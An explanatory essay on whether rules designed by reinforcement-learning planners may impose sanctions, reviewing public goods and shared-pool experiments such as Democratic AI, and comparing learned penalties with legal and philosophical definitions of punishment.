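# Should AI-designed institutions be permitted to punish, and how can learned sanctions be audited?

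## Background: sanctions, shared resources and rules found by optimization

An AI-designed institution is a set of rules for a group of people that a computer program, rather than a committee or legislature, produced by optimization. Most examples so far come from laboratory games in which people play for small sums of money, and the rules often include penalties. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), a trained system divided a shared fund among four players. A player who put in less than about half of the coins they held got almost nothing back. The researchers, most of whom worked at the AI laboratory DeepMind, did not write that rule. It emerged in training, where the system's only task was to find a way of dividing the fund that players would vote for.

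A payout like that is a sanction in the broad sense, because a rule attaches a burden or loss to a person's conduct, whether or not anybody means it as blame. Punishment is narrower because it also expresses condemnation. A *learned sanction* is one that no person wrote and that emerged because it raised the score the system was trained to maximize. Whether anyone may impose such a sanction and how an outsider could check it both depend partly on the problem the rule solves and on who did what to bring it into force.

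### The public goods game

The players in that experiment faced a version of the public goods game, which economists have long used to study why people pay, or don't pay, for things that everyone enjoys. Each member of a group receives some money and decides how much of it to put into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund and shares it out equally, including to those who gave nothing. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, write the payoff of player *i* as

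$$\pi_i = (e - c_i) + \frac{\alpha \sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j}{N}$$

where *e* is the endowment each player starts with, *c* a player's contribution, *N* the number of players and α the multiplier. The bracket is what the player keeps and the fraction is an equal share of the enlarged fund. The multiplier has to lie between 1 and *N*. Below 1, contributing would destroy money. Above *N*, every coin would bring more than a coin back to the person who gave it, and nobody would need persuading.

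In a game with four players, each has 10 coins and the multiplier is 1.6. A coin in the fund becomes 1.6 coins, of which the contributor gets back 0.4. If all four give everything, the fund grows from 40 to 64 and each player gets 16. If one player, called a free rider, gives nothing, the fund grows from 30 to 48 and pays each player 12, but the free rider also keeps the original 10 and finishes with 22.

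| What the other three do | Payoff from giving 10 | Payoff from giving 0 |
|---|---|---|
| All give 10 | 16 | 22 |
| All give 0 | 4 | 10 |

A player who withholds gains 6 coins whatever the others do. Each withholding also reduces the group's total by 6 coins, from 64 to 58 when the first player stops giving and from 46 to 40 when the last one does. If nobody gives, each player ends up with 10 coins instead of the 16 they would each have if everyone gave. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing only their own choice.

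People usually start repeated games with fairly high contributions, then give less over time. Koster and colleagues saw the same decline over ten rounds when the fund paid all players equally.

But equal division is a rule that a designer can change. Suppose the fund pays each player 1.6 times whatever that player put in. A player who contributes all 10 coins now gets 16 regardless of what the others do, and one who contributes nothing keeps 10, so the dilemma is gone. The public good is largely gone too, because each player is now running a private investment account. Inequality also remains, since among players who contribute everything, one who starts with 10 coins ends with 16 and one who starts with 2 ends with 3.2. Many other formulas are possible, and the researchers used the AI system to search for a good one.

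The free rider gets 12 fewer coins under this second rule than under equal division. A rule about sharing can therefore work as a sanction without mentioning a penalty, and the sanction's apparent size depends on which division is used for comparison. The preprint of the 2022 study, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, reproduces the screens that players saw. They showed an equal split as the "original" earnings, next to the amounts after a "referee" had redistributed them, so players could easily see any shortfall as something taken away.

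Experimenters can also let members penalize each other. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used a version in which a member can spend one token to remove three from someone else. This creates a second dilemma, because each member would rather someone else paid for the enforcement. With a central rule that withholds a share, no member has to volunteer to pay.

### Pools that shrink and regrow

Unlike a fishery, the public goods game starts afresh every round. Fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems are common-pool resources, which *Sustainability is possible despite greed* defines by two features: one person's use lowers the resource's value for others, and access is hard to control. Standard game theory predicts that self-interested users will ruin such a resource, an outcome known as the "tragedy of the commons". Perolat and Beattie (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model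 of common-pool resource appropriation*, point out that human societies sometimes find stable ways to avoid it.

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, uses a compact model of a lake with five users. Whatever stock remains after a round's catch doubles, up to the capacity of the lake:

$$S_{t+1} = \min\left(C,\; 2\max[0,\; S_t - H_t]\right)$$

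Here *S* is the stock, *H* the total catch and *C* the capacity, which is 100 units in the easiest setting. Each user needs 7 units a round to stay in the game, or 35 in all, and the lake can supply up to 50 a round indefinitely. If each user takes 12, the first catch of 60 leaves 40, which regrows to 80. The second leaves 20, which regrows to 40. In the third round the users want 60 units but there are only 40, so they empty the lake and it stays empty. The lake would have lasted if each user had taken 10 units, only 2 fewer.

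Most of the learned institutions that matter later in the debate come from a different version of the shared-resource problem, in which a central authority hands out the resource. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), four players start with a pool of 200 units. In each round the authority allocates some or all of the pool, and each player decides how much to keep and how much to give back. Whatever the players give back grows by 40 percent. The pool can never exceed 200 units, and the game ends if it reaches zero.

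If four players each receive 50 and return 36, the 144 units grow to about 202, which refills the pool, and each player keeps 14. If they each return only 25, they keep 25, but the pool falls to 140 and the next equal offer is 35. A single player who keeps all 50 while the others return 36 gains the most in that round, but leaves everyone with a pool of about 151. To hold the pool level, players have to return about 71 percent of what they receive (1 divided by 1.4).

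The paper acknowledges that this differs from the classic problem, in which people take freely from the resource, because the authority in effect sets quotas. This matters for sanctions because an authority that decides every allocation can penalize a player just by offering less, or nothing. A player who receives nothing cannot give anything back, so if future offers depend on past returns, one bad round can shut that player out permanently.

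### How a program finds a rule

Mechanism design is the study of how to choose rules so that self-interested people produce a good result. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a sealed-bid auction. If the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, everyone has a reason to bid less than the item is worth to them. If the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid instead, that reason disappears, because a bidder's own bid determines only whether they win, and someone else's bid sets the price. Bidding less than the item is worth to them risks losing it at a price they would gladly have paid, and bidding more risks winning it at a price they would regret. The best strategy is therefore to bid honestly, even for bidders who care only about their own gain.

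Such neat results are rare. Even an auction with two bidders and two items is only partly solved, according to Tacchetti and colleagues. Real people also don't behave as the theory assumes. Economists can simulate a group and test rules on it, but they usually have to choose those rules by hand.

Reinforcement learning widens the search for rules. A program, usually a neural network, acts and receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm then adjusts the network so that actions that led to higher rewards become more likely. The result is a *policy*, a mapping from what the program observes to what it does. A program that decides what each member of a group receives is called a *planner*, after the "social planner" of economic theory. The 2022 planner used contributions and endowments to set each player's share of the fund. The 2025 planner also received the size of the pool and had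 a memory of the game so far.

The rewards also differed. Training in 2022 maximized votes, and training in 2025 maximized the total that players kept over the whole game. Neither reward explicitly included penalties, so if a penalty appears in the finished policy, the only support from training is that policies containing it scored well. That is some evidence that the penalty works, at least on the players in the training runs, but it is no evidence that the penalized player did anything wrong.

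Sanctions are an unsurprising result because a planner of this type cannot make anyone contribute. It can influence conduct only through allocation, by giving more to some people or less to others. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) includes this restriction in its research question, which is whether a planner can improve cooperation through local allocations "without directly controlling individual strategies".

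Training a planner on live people would take too long and cost too much. The researchers therefore recorded people playing, trained other networks to imitate them, and trained the planner on these imitations, called *virtual players*. In the 2022 study, the virtual players copied how people voted as well as how they contributed. In *The AI Economist*, a study of learned tax policy, the simulated citizens instead learned for themselves in response to the taxes. This makes training highly unstable, because every change in the planner's policy changes what the citizens are trying to maximize.

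Virtual players are networks that imitate people living under an earlier rule, but the planner uses them to predict behaviour under a new one. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a general paradox in which finding a good rule requires a good model of people, but building that model requires data from people living under the good rule. The practical remedy is to test the rule with real participants, as both Koster studies did. In the 2025 game, their results closely matched the simulated ones. This supports the method in a stylized game with players from the UK and the USA, but rules for other settings still need human tests, especially if they include a harsh penalty that few of the recorded players ever met.

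### Designing, enacting and applying a rule

For a parking fine, somebody drafts the bylaw, a council passes it, and a warden puts a ticket on a particular car. *Designing* a rule means working out its content, *enacting* it means deciding that it binds the group, and *applying* it means settling what it requires in one person's case and carrying that out. An AI system might do any of the three, and an objection to its doing one often doesn't apply to another.

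Politicians and lawyers already draw part of this distinction. Roberta Metsola, President of the European Parliament, told members that AI can help draft amendments but that they must remain personally responsible for legislative decisions (Kitson, 2026, *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws*). The Parliament is preparing rules on the subject (Stanciuc, 2026, *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking*). The legal scholar Mauro Zamboni similarly separates gathering and organizing knowledge from legislative judgment, which he says belongs to democratically authorized institutions (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, 2026, *Zamboni on Artificial Intelligence in Legislative Governance*).

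In practice AI drafting is often shared work. Congressional staff in the United States write bills with the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT, and Stan (2026), in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*, reports that congressional lawyers spend longer repairing these drafts than they would spend drafting. A purer case comes from Porto Alegre in Brazil. Jeantet and Savarese (2023), in *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer*, describe how the councilman Ramiro Rosário gave ChatGPT a 49-word prompt and submitted the resulting ordinance unchanged, without telling colleagues where it came from. The council's 36 members passed it unanimously. (It was not a sanction: it stopped the city from charging residents for replacing stolen water meters.)

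With three acts and two kinds of actor there are eight combinations.

| Designs | Enacts | Applies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | People | The parking fine |
| AI | People | People | The Porto Alegre ordinance |
| People | AI | People | The nearest case is a test ballot: Rehm had language models vote on a fixed law removing a named agent, and no removal followed |
| People | People | AI | Comparison groups in the 2025 pool game: researchers wrote a formula and put it into force, and software computed each player's allocation |
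| AI | AI | People | An imagined case: one model drafts a housing association's fines, a second approves them, and a caretaker collects the money |
| AI | People | AI | The 2022 experiment: a planner's rule won the players' vote, and the planner then divided the fund |
| People | AI | AI | In the game of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, language models choose each round between a group with sanctions and one without, then hand out the sanctions |
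| AI | AI | AI | In the main runs of Rehm's lake, language models write laws as computer code and vote on them, and software executes those that pass every round |

The software in the fourth row only evaluates a formula, so "AI" is a loose label for it. But automated penalties in everyday life often work the same way, and the person penalized may not care how sophisticated the program is.

In the preprint, Koster and colleagues reject what they call "AI government". They distinguish developing a policy from implementing it and leave implementation to elected representatives. However, "implementation" covers two of the three acts, putting a rule into force and carrying it out, and their own experiment separated the two, since people voted on the rule and a program carried it out. Players spent ten rounds under each of two rival rules before they voted, so the researchers had put the rules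 into force for those rounds. The vote applied only to a final block of four rounds, and a lottery weighted by the votes decided which rule was used, so a rule with three of the four votes had a three-in-four chance of returning. In the main experiments of the 2025 pool game, the players had no vote on the rule they played under.

Rules are usually written down before anyone enforces them. A trained planner skips this step, because the same network contains the rule and computes each payout. The councillors in Porto Alegre could read every word of what they were passing, though they did not know who had written it. The players in 2022, by contrast, had to learn each rule by watching what it paid them, and then vote on it without ever having seen it written down.

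## The penalties that learned institutions have discovered

The rule that players voted for in the 2022 experiment beat several that people had written. One is equal division, which Koster and colleagues call "strict egalitarian". Another, "libertarian", pays each player 1.6 times their own contribution. The third, "liberal egalitarian", divides the fund according to the fraction of their own coins that each player put in, so someone who gives 2 coins out of 4 gets the same share as someone who gives 5 out of 10.

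The difference matters because in four of the five versions of the game, one player received 10 coins a round and the other three received fewer. Suppose the other three have 4 coins each and everyone contributes 4. The 16 coins in the fund become 25.6. Equal division and the libertarian rule both pay each player 6.4. The liberal egalitarian rule pays the richest player 3.0 and the others 7.5 each, because the richest player gave 40 percent of what they had and the others gave everything.

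Splitting the fund equally helps people who start with little, but it gives the richest player little reason to contribute. If all four players give everything, the fund grows to 35.2 coins and each gets 8.8, but the richest player could have kept 10 by giving nothing. In an experiment with 756 players, the poorer players quickly learned to contribute more under this rule, but the richest player's contributions stayed flat when the others started with only 2 or 4 coins. A designer who wants votes therefore has to please the three poorer players while keeping the richest one contributing, because that player can add the most to the fund.

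### Training a rule to win votes

The researchers trained the virtual players on records of about 4,000 people playing pilot versions of the game. The virtual players predicted a person's next contribution from the current round and a memory of earlier ones. In the pilots, the best predictor of a person's vote was their relative payout (what they got from the fund divided by the coins they started with), so the researchers had the virtual players vote on that basis.

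Then they trained the planner. At each step, software simulated two batches of 512 games, one under the planner's current policy and one under the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a simulated tournament among hand-written rules. The software estimated how many votes the planner would win and adjusted the planner's network to raise that number. After 10,000 steps, the researchers froze the network and tested it with new people. Those games supplied data for better virtual players, and the researchers could then repeat the process.

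The planner received little information besides the current round's contributions and endowments. It had no memory, so a player's earlier rounds could not affect the payout. The network's design also guaranteed that payouts did not depend on whether someone was player 1 or player 4.

Like the liberal egalitarian rule, the finished policy paid players according to the fraction of their coins they contributed. But it gave almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half. Since the shares always added up to the whole fund, the money withheld from these players went to the others.

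The planner could not touch the coins a player kept, so a player who gives none of their 10 coins finishes the round with at least 10. A player who gives 4 and gets almost nothing back finishes with little more than 6. Giving just under the threshold therefore leaves a player worst off, behind even someone who gives nothing. Tacchetti and colleagues describe the withholding as an incentive to give at least half. That is right for a player choosing between 4 coins and 6, but less obviously so for one choosing between 4 and none.

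In the main vote, 2,508 people tried the learned rule and one of the three hand-written rules, in varying order, then chose between them. Two further experiments used alternatives described below.

| Rival | How it divided the fund | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 1.6 times each player's own contribution | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | By the fraction of coins contributed | 54.5% |
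| Planner trained on rational players | Mostly to the poorer players when endowments were unequal | 57.2% |
| Trained human referees | As each referee chose | 62.4% |

The closest contest, against the liberal egalitarian rule, depended heavily on how unequal the players were. With 10 coins each, 64.5 percent preferred the learned rule. Across the two most unequal versions its share fell to 47.4 percent, which was not reliably different from a tie. Koster and colleagues give a finer breakdown in the preprint, where the learned rule got only 43.5 percent when one player had 10 coins and the others had 2. (The counts in that breakdown add up to 1,768 votes instead of the 1,744 in the main text, which would lower the overall share from 54.5 to 53.8 percent.)

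Koster and colleagues conclude that people in social dilemmas prefer rules that sanction free riders. The most relevant test of the penalty is the vote between the learned rule and the liberal egalitarian rule, which is the closest in the experiment to the learned rule without its threshold. The majority for the learned rule was small and disappeared when inequality was high. The learned rule also beat equal division and the libertarian rule, but it differs from them in many ways, so those wins are little evidence about the penalty in particular. The votes support the learned rule as a whole, in some conditions, much better than they support its sanction.

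The players who voted had learned each rule only by experience. In a summary for DeepMind's website, Koster and colleagues explain that players knew the rules only as the decisions of "referee A" and "referee B", and that nobody told them an AI system had designed one of them. The researchers acknowledge that a verbal explanation might have changed how people behaved, and that players might have preferred a human referee if they had known which was which.

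After voting, players answered seven questions about the two referees. According to the preprint, the best predictor of a vote by far was which referee the player thought would make them better off. Judgments of fairness also predicted votes, but less strongly. So a vote for the learned rule mostly reflected a player's satisfaction with their own results. That is a reasonable basis for voting, but it doesn't show that the player approved of a penalty they may never have noticed.

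Koster and colleagues called their method "Democratic AI", and the name drew criticism. Saetra (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, calls the method "essentially experimental economics coupled with machine learning". Koster and colleagues claim less than the name suggests. They reject "AI government" and write that the method is "not a recipe for deploying AI in the public sphere". In the preprint, they add that people choose the rival rules, interpret the finished policy and decide whether anyone should use it. In a later review, Tacchetti and colleagues still describe the field as largely at the proof-of-concept stage and note that its practitioners do not consider such rules ready for real use, least of all in redistributing wealth.

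### The rival that neglected the richest player

Collecting data from thousands of people is expensive, so the researchers also tested whether they could do without it by training a second planner with "rational players", which did not imitate anybody. Each player started with a random level of generosity. After every round, it adjusted its contribution in whichever direction would raise its own immediate payoff, assuming the others would not change theirs. These players also knew the sharing rule exactly, which no human player did. The researchers kept the human-derived voting formula and otherwise trained the second planner in the same way as the first.

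When endowments were unequal, this planner learned to pay out mainly to the three poorer players, who could outvote the richest one. This failed with real people because the richest player soon stopped contributing, the fund shrank, and the poorer players lost out too. Of 736 participants, 421 preferred the rule trained on imitations of people.

The preference varied with how many coins the players started with. The rule trained on imitations got 66.7 percent of the votes when the poorer players had 6 coins, but only 51.4 percent when they had 4. When everyone had 10 coins, the two rules performed almost identically, and 47.9 percent chose the one trained on imitations. The rational players seem to have been a fair substitute for humans only when everyone started with the same amount.

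Because the two planners differed only in their training partners, the neglect of the richest player must have come from how the rational players behaved. A planner can treat a simulated person badly without hurting its results if that person tolerates more than a real one would. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a similar problem in the AI Economist, whose simulated citizens also learned to pursue their own gain. Its planner settled on tax rates above 50 percent at every income level and as high as 80 percent for lower incomes. They suggest such results may arise because real people use rules of thumb and have biases that the simulated ones lack.

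For the last comparison, the researchers recruited 61 former players as referees. The referees trained for up to an hour, practised on virtual players and earned £2 for every vote they won. Unlike the planner, they could remember what each player had done in earlier rounds. The researchers delayed the planner's decisions to match human response times so that speed would not affect the votes. The comparison used the version of the game in which one player had 10 coins and the other three had 4 each.

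The planner's rule beat the human referees with 62.4 percent of the votes. The referees were less willing than the planner to give the richest player a very low payout, and they did not sufficiently reward poorer players who contributed generously from the little they had. Their payouts generally depended less on contributions. The planner was therefore both harsher and more popular than people doing the same job for the same incentive, though it also had far more practice. It is hard to separate how much its harshness and its better rewards each contributed to its advantage, because every coin taken from one player went to another.

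### Short exclusions from a shared pool

In the common-pool game, which lasted 40 rounds, Koster and colleagues compared the planner trained to maximize players' total earnings with three simple rules from one family. The offer to player *i* in round *t* is

$$e_{i,t} = w\,\frac{R_t}{p} + (1-w)\,R_t\,\frac{c_{i,t-1}}{\sum_j c_{j,t-1}}$$

where *R* is the size of the pool, *p* the number of players, *c* what a player returned in the previous round and *w* a number between 0 and 1. With *w* at 1, everyone gets an equal share whatever they did. With *w* at 0, offers are proportional to what people last returned. The "mixed" rule sets *w* at 0.5.

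All three rules did badly. The pool lasted to the end in only 5 percent of games under equal shares, 30 percent under the mixed rule, and 60 percent under the proportional rule, but never with all four players still taking part under the proportional rule. Under that rule, a player who returned nothing even once was out for good. In some games only one player was left to maintain the pool and live off it, so there was no longer a dilemma.

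The researchers trained the planner much as before, starting from 537 recorded games. Unlike the 2022 planner, this one had a memory and could leave part of the pool undistributed. In the first experiment, 640 people played in groups of four. Forty groups played under each of the three simple rules, and another 40 played under the planner.

Players under the planner kept about 150 percent more than players under the proportional rule, the best of the other three. The amounts they kept were also more equal. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one person has everything, was just over 0.2 under the planner and just under 0.4 under the proportional rule. It was about 0.1 under the equal and mixed rules, but only because nobody earned much. Under the planner, 65 percent of games lasted to the end, and the paper reports that 55 percent of those still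 had all four players.

The planner kept more people in the game than the proportional rule did, though it did not sustain the pool much more often. It also penalized players differently, often cutting them off, typically for about one to five rounds, and then making them a fairly generous offer. The researchers think this generosity helped to coax people back into contributing. They compare the pattern to "generous tit-for-tat", a strategy for repeated games in which a player answers a selfish move in kind but forgives quickly.

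The size of the readmission offer mattered because players could only return whole coins. Someone who received less than one unit could not return anything even if they wanted to, so a very small offer would have kept an excluded player effectively shut out.

The planner was also harsher when the pool was low. To test whether the pool's size caused this, the researchers gave the planner false information about it during games with virtual players. When they understated the pool by 90 percent, the planner's offers became about as unequal as those of the proportional rule. When they exaggerated the pool, the offers became more equal. This is better evidence than a correlation because the real pool and the players' conduct had not changed.

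Some players lost their next offer even though they had just made a sizable return, so the published paper slightly oversimplifies when it describes the exclusions as temporary sanctions on defectors. The preprint of the same study, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), plots what players had returned just before each exclusion. Exclusions after sizable returns were more common under the planner than under the simpler, readable rule that the researchers later derived from it.

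Recent conduct was also a weaker guide to the planner's treatment than "sanctioning defectors" suggests. Under the proportional rule, a player's last return completely determines the next offer. Under the planner, the offer was more closely related to what the player returned after receiving it than to what they had returned before, partly because nobody can return more than they get. Players in the first experiment had no explanation of the rule, and a player cut off after a generous round had no way to work out why.

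### Why maximizing produces penalties

The simplest reason is that a planner of this sort cannot reward one player without taking from another. In the 2022 game, the fund was fixed once the contributions were in, so every extra coin for a generous player came out of another player's payout. If larger payouts for contributors raise contributions, training will favour them, and everyone else will receive less.

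Penalties can also emerge when a planner has its own money to hand out. In *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, an early work on learned incentives, Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) gave a planner the power to add to or subtract from the payoffs of two artificial learners to maximize their total welfare. The planner chose its incentives by estimating how they would change each learner's next update. The learners came to defect on each other without the planner and to cooperate when it was present. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that, during training in the Prisoner's Dilemma, such a planner first paid bonuses for cooperation. Once cooperation was common, it stopped paying and relied on punishing defection, which had become cheaper. When the researchers switched the planner off, at least one of the learners went back to defecting. Later work replaced artificial learners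 with people. Tacchetti and colleagues describe one project that began with a random sharing rule and, after about seven rounds of collecting human votes and retraining, arrived at a rule more popular than strong hand-written ones.

The planner switches from bonuses to punishments because it needs to punish less often once most players cooperate. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Baumann and colleagues used, a player gains 1 point by defecting, whatever the other player does. A bonus of slightly more than 1 for cooperating removes the temptation, and so does a fine of slightly more than 1 for defecting. If players cooperate 95 times out of 100, the planner has to give the bonus 95 times but impose the fine only 5 times. A planner whose score falls with the total size of its bonuses and fines will therefore tend towards fines as behaviour improves. This advantage depends on the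 threat of a fine deterring players, because the planner has to impose many fines if many people keep defecting.

The planner's objective then determines who bears the penalties. In the 2022 study, the virtual players voted according to their payout divided by their endowment. In the game with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4, a coin adds 0.1 to the richest player's ratio but 0.25 to a poorer player's. Suppose two rules are tied, and one is then changed to take 3 coins from the richest player in each of ten rounds and give one to each of the others. If contributions stayed the same, the voting formula would give each poorer player about a 97 percent chance of choosing the changed rule and the richest player about a 1 percent chance. The rule's expected number of votes would rise from 2 to about 2.9.

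Contributions do change, however, and the planner trained on imitations of people could not go that far without losing the richest player's coins. Even so, the objective itself favours the majority. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority". They consider it less acute in their game because the minority was the better-off player, and they suggest adding terms to the objective to protect minorities, as laws often do.

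A planner that maximises total earnings, by contrast, counts a unit the same whoever keeps it, so it has no direct reason to favour the poor, the generous or the majority. Total earnings depend on whether the pool can regrow. Suppose three players always return 90 percent of what they receive and the fourth returns 20 percent. The planner can divide the whole pool equally among all four, or exclude the fourth player and divide it among the other three.

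| Pool now | Offer | Kept by players this round | Pool next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Equal | 27.5 | 101.5 |
| 100 | Fourth player excluded | 10 | 126 |
| 200 | Equal | 55 | 200 |
| 200 | Fourth player excluded | 20 | 200 |

With a pool of 100, the players lose 17.5 units now through exclusion but leave the pool 24.5 units larger, which can be a good trade if many rounds remain. With a full pool, they lose 35 units and gain nothing, because the pool cannot grow past 200. The fourth player behaves identically in every row, so the best response changes only because the pool does. This fits the harsher treatment that the researchers observed when resources were scarce. It also gives a reason besides mercy to readmit people once the pool is nearly full, since the surplus would otherwise be wasted.

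The learned policy in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* also depended on the level of resources, and on how many connections a player had in the network. That planner worked only with simulated players, so it is not evidence of how people would respond, but it suggests that the pattern is not limited to four-player games.

Equality was a by-product in the pool game, since it was not part of the planner's reward. In later simulations, the researchers retrained the planner with a penalty for unequal earnings subtracted from its reward, and gradually increased the penalty's weight. As the weight rose, both inequality and the total that players kept fell. The researchers had to choose the weight themselves, because training could only find the best policy for a given weight.

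## What counts as punishment

On most accounts, an unpleasant result isn't enough to make something a punishment, though a player who gave 4 coins and got almost nothing back might reasonably call it one. The word matters because philosophers and courts demand more of punishment than of a price or a tax, including proof that the person did something wrong.

### Hart's conditions and Feinberg's addition

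The best-known definition comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who built on work by Antony Flew. Thomsen (2022), in *What is punishment?*, examines Hart's five conditions for the standard case:

1. It involves pain or something else that people normally find unpleasant.
2. It is for an offence against legal rules.
3. It falls on an actual or supposed offender, for that offence.
4. Human beings other than the offender administer it intentionally.
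5. An authority within the legal system concerned imposes it.

A penalty that software imposes seems to fail the fourth condition, which refers to human beings. Thomsen thinks this reference is a mistake, since the Vulcans of *Star Trek* could presumably punish people too. If punishing requires intention, that requirement already excludes anything that can't form an intention, so the reference to humans is unnecessary.

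Joel Feinberg argued in 1965 that definitions like Hart's leave out condemnation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* lists parking tickets, demotions and failing grades among the "nonpunitive penalties" he contrasted with punishment. For Feinberg, punishment is a conventional way of expressing the resentment and disapproval of the punisher or of the people in whose name the punisher acts. Hoskins's *Collateral Legal Consequences and Criminal Sentencing* combines this with Hart's emphasis on intention, holding that people who punish must intend both to burden the offender and to convey censure.

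### Prices, taxes, exclusions and compensation

Hoskins tests whether a burden is intended by asking whether the measure would still achieve its purpose if nobody minded it. Compensation would still repair the victim's loss, and confiscating stolen goods would still return them to their owner, but a prison sentence would fail if people regarded prison as a luxury. The test also works for taxes and prices, which Hoskins does not discuss in detail.

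| Measure | Its job | If nobody minded it |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Repair a victim's loss | Would still work |
| Protective exclusion | Keep someone away from a situation where they are dangerous | Would still work |
| Tax for revenue | Raise money | Would still work |
| Price meant to reduce use | Make people do less of something permitted | Would fail |
| Punishment | Condemn or deter something forbidden | Would fail |

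The last two rows have the same answer, so whether a burden is intended can't distinguish a deterrent price from a punishment. A price lets people do something if they pay, while a punishment condemns them for doing it.

Withheld benefits are harder to classify because they can serve several of these purposes. Barring a convicted fraudster from jobs that involve other people's money protects those people, and Hoskins does not count it as punishment if that is its only purpose. But Hoskins thinks that denying people with convictions welfare support or student loans often looks like punishment, because it has no clear protective purpose. The distinction can affect a sentence. In 2016 a US judge, Frederic Block, gave a defendant a year's probation instead of the recommended 33 to 41 months in prison, partly because the conviction would trigger many such restrictions. Hoskins would allow a judge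 to reduce a sentence in this way only for the restrictions that are punitive.

The line between a fine and a price can also be unclear to the people paying. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., but some parents came late, and a teacher had to wait with their children. After counting late arrivals for four weeks, the researchers introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres. Parents at least ten minutes late had to pay 10 shekels per child, a little under $3. The researchers removed the fine after twelve weeks and kept counting for another four.

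| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8 | 16 | 19 |
| Four centres without it | 10 | 9 | 8 |

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. Parents may have seen the teacher's waiting as a kindness they shouldn't abuse, until the fine turned it into a service they could buy. Or, because the contract did not mention lateness, parents may have feared that their child would lose the place if they were late repeatedly, then inferred from the small fine that nothing worse would happen. Only the first explanation involves a fine becoming a price, and the researchers could not rule out either. The study is therefore better evidence that a small fine can backfire than that a fine is a price.

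Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the experiment in ten centres with changes that the economist Ariel Rubinstein had suggested, and lateness again rose and stayed high after the fine ended. But the original paper allows that a large enough fine would reduce lateness, and people who later answered survey versions of the scenario said a fine would make them late less often. In the *Fee vs Fine* experiment, participants could take money and faced a charge of the same size either beforehand, as a fee, or afterwards, as a fine. Only the fee significantly reduced the total taken. Some people took more when they faced the fine, and others stopped taking anything.

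The amount alone doesn't determine what a charge means to people. The Haifa parents could read on a notice board that the payment was a fine. The players in the 2022 experiment had no such notice and had to guess from their payouts whether they were paying for something allowed or had done something wrong.

### Legal tests that look past the label

If a government could avoid trial rights by calling a punishment something else, it would have a strong reason to do so. Courts therefore look at what a measure does as well as what the law calls it.

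The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025) explains how the court decides whether someone faces a "criminal charge", which brings the Convention's strongest fair-trial rights. The court applies the three "Engel criteria" from a 1976 case about Dutch soldiers: how national law classifies the offence, the nature of the offence, and the severity of the maximum penalty. If national law classifies the offence as criminal, the charge is also criminal under the Convention. Otherwise the court considers the other two criteria, and either can be enough. To assess the nature of the offence, the court asks, among other things, whether the rule binds everyone or only a particular group, whether it aims to punish or deter, and whether a penalty depends on a finding of guilt.

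A minor traffic offence can count as criminal, although the court may then apply some of the trial guarantees less strictly. But in a 2013 Austrian case, the court held that disciplinary proceedings in which a lawyer risked being struck off the register were not criminal, because the rules applied only to members of a profession and striking off was not necessarily permanent. A person can therefore lose their livelihood without facing a criminal charge, though the Convention's separate protections for civil disputes may still apply. Goss, in *The Engel criteria in the 21st century*, criticizes the court's recent use of the criteria as irrationally flexible and deferential.

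The main American test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kennedy v. Mendoza-Martinez* (1963). Congress had stripped citizenship from people who left the country, or stayed away, in wartime or a national emergency to avoid military service. The court held that this was punishment and that Congress could not impose it without the safeguards of a criminal trial. It listed seven questions for such cases:

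1. Does the measure impose a disability or restraint?
2. Have people historically regarded it as punishment?
3. Does it apply only to someone who acted with a guilty state of mind?
4. Does it serve retribution or deterrence?
5. Is the conduct already a crime?
6. Does the measure have a plausible purpose other than punishment?
7. Is it excessive for that other purpose?

The answers can point in different directions, and the court has never treated the list as decisive. In *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), it held that confining people whom a state considered dangerous sexual predators was not punishment, even though they lost their liberty as prisoners do. The state used past crimes only as evidence of danger and did not require a conviction or a guilty state of mind, and confinement was unlikely to deter these people because of their condition. The man challenging the law also had a heavy burden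 of proof because the state had classified the confinement as civil.

### Four cases

A low contributor who receives a near-zero payout loses money compared with an equal split, and the loss depends directly on what they contributed. But nobody had told players to give half their coins, so the low contributor broke no announced rule, and no message blamed them. The payout is a sanction, but it works more like a steep price for keeping coins than a punishment. If the group announced that everyone owed half and that holding back was cheating, the same payout from the same network could become a punishment.

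In the pool game, excluding a player from allocations for a few rounds can protect the resource even if the player doesn't mind, as with the earlier player who returned 20 percent whatever happened. Exclusion may also make players return more later, in which case its unpleasantness matters. Researchers could separate the two effects by retraining the planner on virtual players who don't respond to being excluded. Exclusions that remained would be protective, and those that disappeared would have depended on changing behaviour. Without blame, neither kind would amount to punishment. Some exclusions also followed sizable returns, so it isn't always clear that they were for anything the player did.

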